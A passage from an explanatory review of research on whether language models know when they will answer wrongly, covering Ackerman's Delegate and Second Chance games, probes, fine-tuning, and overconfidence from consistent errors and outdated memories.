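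The design probably also exaggerates the difference. Suppose Llama's hidden states contain a signal that Llama will answer a question correctly. On most questions, this makes Gemma likelier to answer correctly too, so a probe that predicts Gemma's results from Llama's states learns to treat the signal as evidence that Gemma will be correct. Where the two models disagree, the same signal pushes the probe toward the wrong prediction and lowers its performance. This can happen only if at least some of the models have private information, but the difference overstates how much the target model has.

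Experiments on other kinds of self-prediction also have mixed results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behavior and each other's. Neither model predicted its own behavior better than the other did. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested explanations instead, and found that a model's own explanations of its behavior were more useful for predicting what it would do than explanations from models in other families, even stronger ones. Neither study tested whether a model knows which questions it will get wrong.

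### Ackerman's games

A model can describe its own uncertainty convincingly because its training text contains many similar descriptions. Ackerman therefore borrowed an approach from research on animals, which can't report their confidence but can decline a difficult trial. In the Delegate Game, a model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate, and producing a confidence rating doesn't help it.

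Each model first took an ordinary test, which recorded its answers and, where available, their token probabilities. The game prompt then showed 50 earlier questions with the model's answers and marked which questions a fictitious teammate had answered correctly.

The questions were 447 graduate-level science questions from GPQA and 500 questions about obscure facts from SimpleQA. Ackerman used both sets in multiple-choice and short-answer form. The models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and three other companies, and ranged from Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024, to GPT-5, released in August 2025.

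The main measure is a partial correlation, which correlates the decision with the earlier result after removing whatever the control variables can explain from both. The controls were topic, human-rated difficulty or the type of answer required, length, and the share of characters that aren't letters. For models with token probabilities, Ackerman added the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

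The correlation described earlier was at most 0.3 with past correctness and almost 0.5 with the uncertainty of the earlier answer. Squaring these values shows that the two relationships account for at most 9% and almost 25% of the remaining variation, respectively.

There are two reasons not to treat these numbers as a direct measure of the models' self-knowledge. In the first test, the probability of the chosen answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.5 and 0.75, so a model that followed this signal perfectly would still have delegated many questions it had answered correctly. The models also gave a different answer in the game than in the first test on nearly 30% of the questions they chose to answer.

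Delegating too rarely also lowers the correlation. Suppose a model would get half the questions right and delegates 20% of all the questions, every one of which it would have got wrong. The correlation between answering and being right is then only 0.5, even though no delegation was a mistake. Most of the OpenAI models leaned towards answering. *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an interim report on the same research, found that Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash instead delegated too much.

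Visible features of the questions often misled the models. Nearly 30% of the features that significantly predicted delegation predicted it in the wrong direction. For example, several models delegated questions with numerical answers more often, although they did better than average on them. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team scored higher than either member would have alone, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA.

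In the multiple-choice version of the game, the token for delegating competes directly with the answer letters, so the model can delegate on hard questions even if that token's logit never changes. Suppose the logit is always 2. On an easy question, the right letter has a logit of 4, so the model answers. On a hard one, all four letters have a logit of 1.5, so the model delegates. A token that opens a search call competes with the first word of a direct answer in the same way.

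A choice made through competition between tokens would still show self-knowledge in the modest sense, since it would depend on the model's own uncertainty, but the model wouldn't have to assess that uncertainty separately. Ackerman tested for this by having some of the models choose only between "answer" and "delegate", and showing them the question again if they chose to answer. The link between their choices and their earlier uncertainty became weaker but generally remained, so competition between tokens doesn't fully explain the link.

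The game also worked better than asking a model how confident it was. In most cases, choices in the game were more closely related to the uncertainty of the earlier answers than stated confidence was, and less closely related to visible difficulty.

The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can predict its own answer. The prompt tells the model that its earlier answer was wrong, whether or not it was, and asks for a different one without showing the original. A model that could predict what it would answer could avoid repeating it. Ackerman's baseline was a neutral prompt stating that the earlier answer had been lost.

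Many models changed their answers more often than under the neutral prompt, but at best about half as often as they should have. Some could have done this by choosing at random, picking implausible options or becoming more erratic. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed checks against all these explanations on both sets of questions. They weren't the best at delegating, so anticipating an answer and judging its reliability appear to be separate abilities.

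Ackerman's controls don't include other models' results on the same questions, so a model could do well after all the corrections by delegating the questions language models generally fail. The study makes a good case for a weak signal beyond simple features of the wording, but it doesn't test privileged access. Newer models generally did better, so the 2025 figures may understate what current models can do.

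Training can strengthen the link between this signal and what a model does. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* trained Llama-3.1-8B on the Delegate Game using only "answer" and "delegate" labels. The model's stated confidence then matched its uncertainty about the answer options more closely, although it had not been trained to state a confidence level. Changing the relevant directions in the model's hidden states altered its stated confidence but left its accuracy mostly intact. This supports the premise that an internal signal influences the output, but a model can still be quite certain of a wrong answer.

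### Consistent errors and stale memories

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, examined that distinction by training ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. They measured accuracy as the probability the original model gives to the right option. Before training, the models' stated confidence correlated with accuracy at 0.04. After training, a readout from the hidden states correlated with accuracy at 0.73 on topics absent from the training data.

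The researchers then compared this confidence with a second quantity, the model's *consistency*. If $H$ is the entropy of its probabilities over $M$ options,

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

Consistency is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when the model always picks the same one, right or wrong. If a model gives a wrong option a probability of 0.97 and each of the three others 0.01, its accuracy is 0.01 but its consistency is 0.88.

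On medical questions from new topics, one Qwen model's trained confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. This confidence was far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, where the new topics were much closer to the training data, the correlation with accuracy was 0.99. Across the models, confidence began to track consistency early in training, and this carried over to other subjects. It began to predict accuracy later, and only on questions similar to those in training.

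Consistency is information about the model that a text-only classifier might have trouble predicting. It is useful because a capable model that always gives the same answer is usually right. But it doesn't reveal the errors a model makes every time, which are the ones where a lookup would help most.

*The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models* (ICML 2026) describes when models are likely to be overconfident. It tests models weakened in ways such as reducing their size, degrading part of their memory, cutting their reasoning short and storing their weights less precisely. It also tests answers based on supplied evidence. Models with similar accuracy often differed greatly in overconfidence. They were much more overconfident when their memories were partial or outdated than when they had no relevant knowledge or answered from evidence.

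That is compatible with the finding in *The Confidence Dichotomy* that tools supplying evidence make agents overconfident, because the comparisons are different. Noisy search results can make a model more overconfident than feedback from a code interpreter does, and still leave it less overconfident than an outdated memory would.

The kind of error a model makes affects how self-aware it appears. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, with an average confidence of 0.90 on those 60. If the other 40 are about invented people, its average confidence on them might be 0.40, a gap of 0.50. If they are about facts that changed after its training, its average confidence might be 0.85, a gap of only 0.05, even though accuracy is 60% in both cases. A benchmark built around unknown names could therefore show a large gap for a model that would still name Tim Cook as the head of Apple without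 searching to see whether that had changed.
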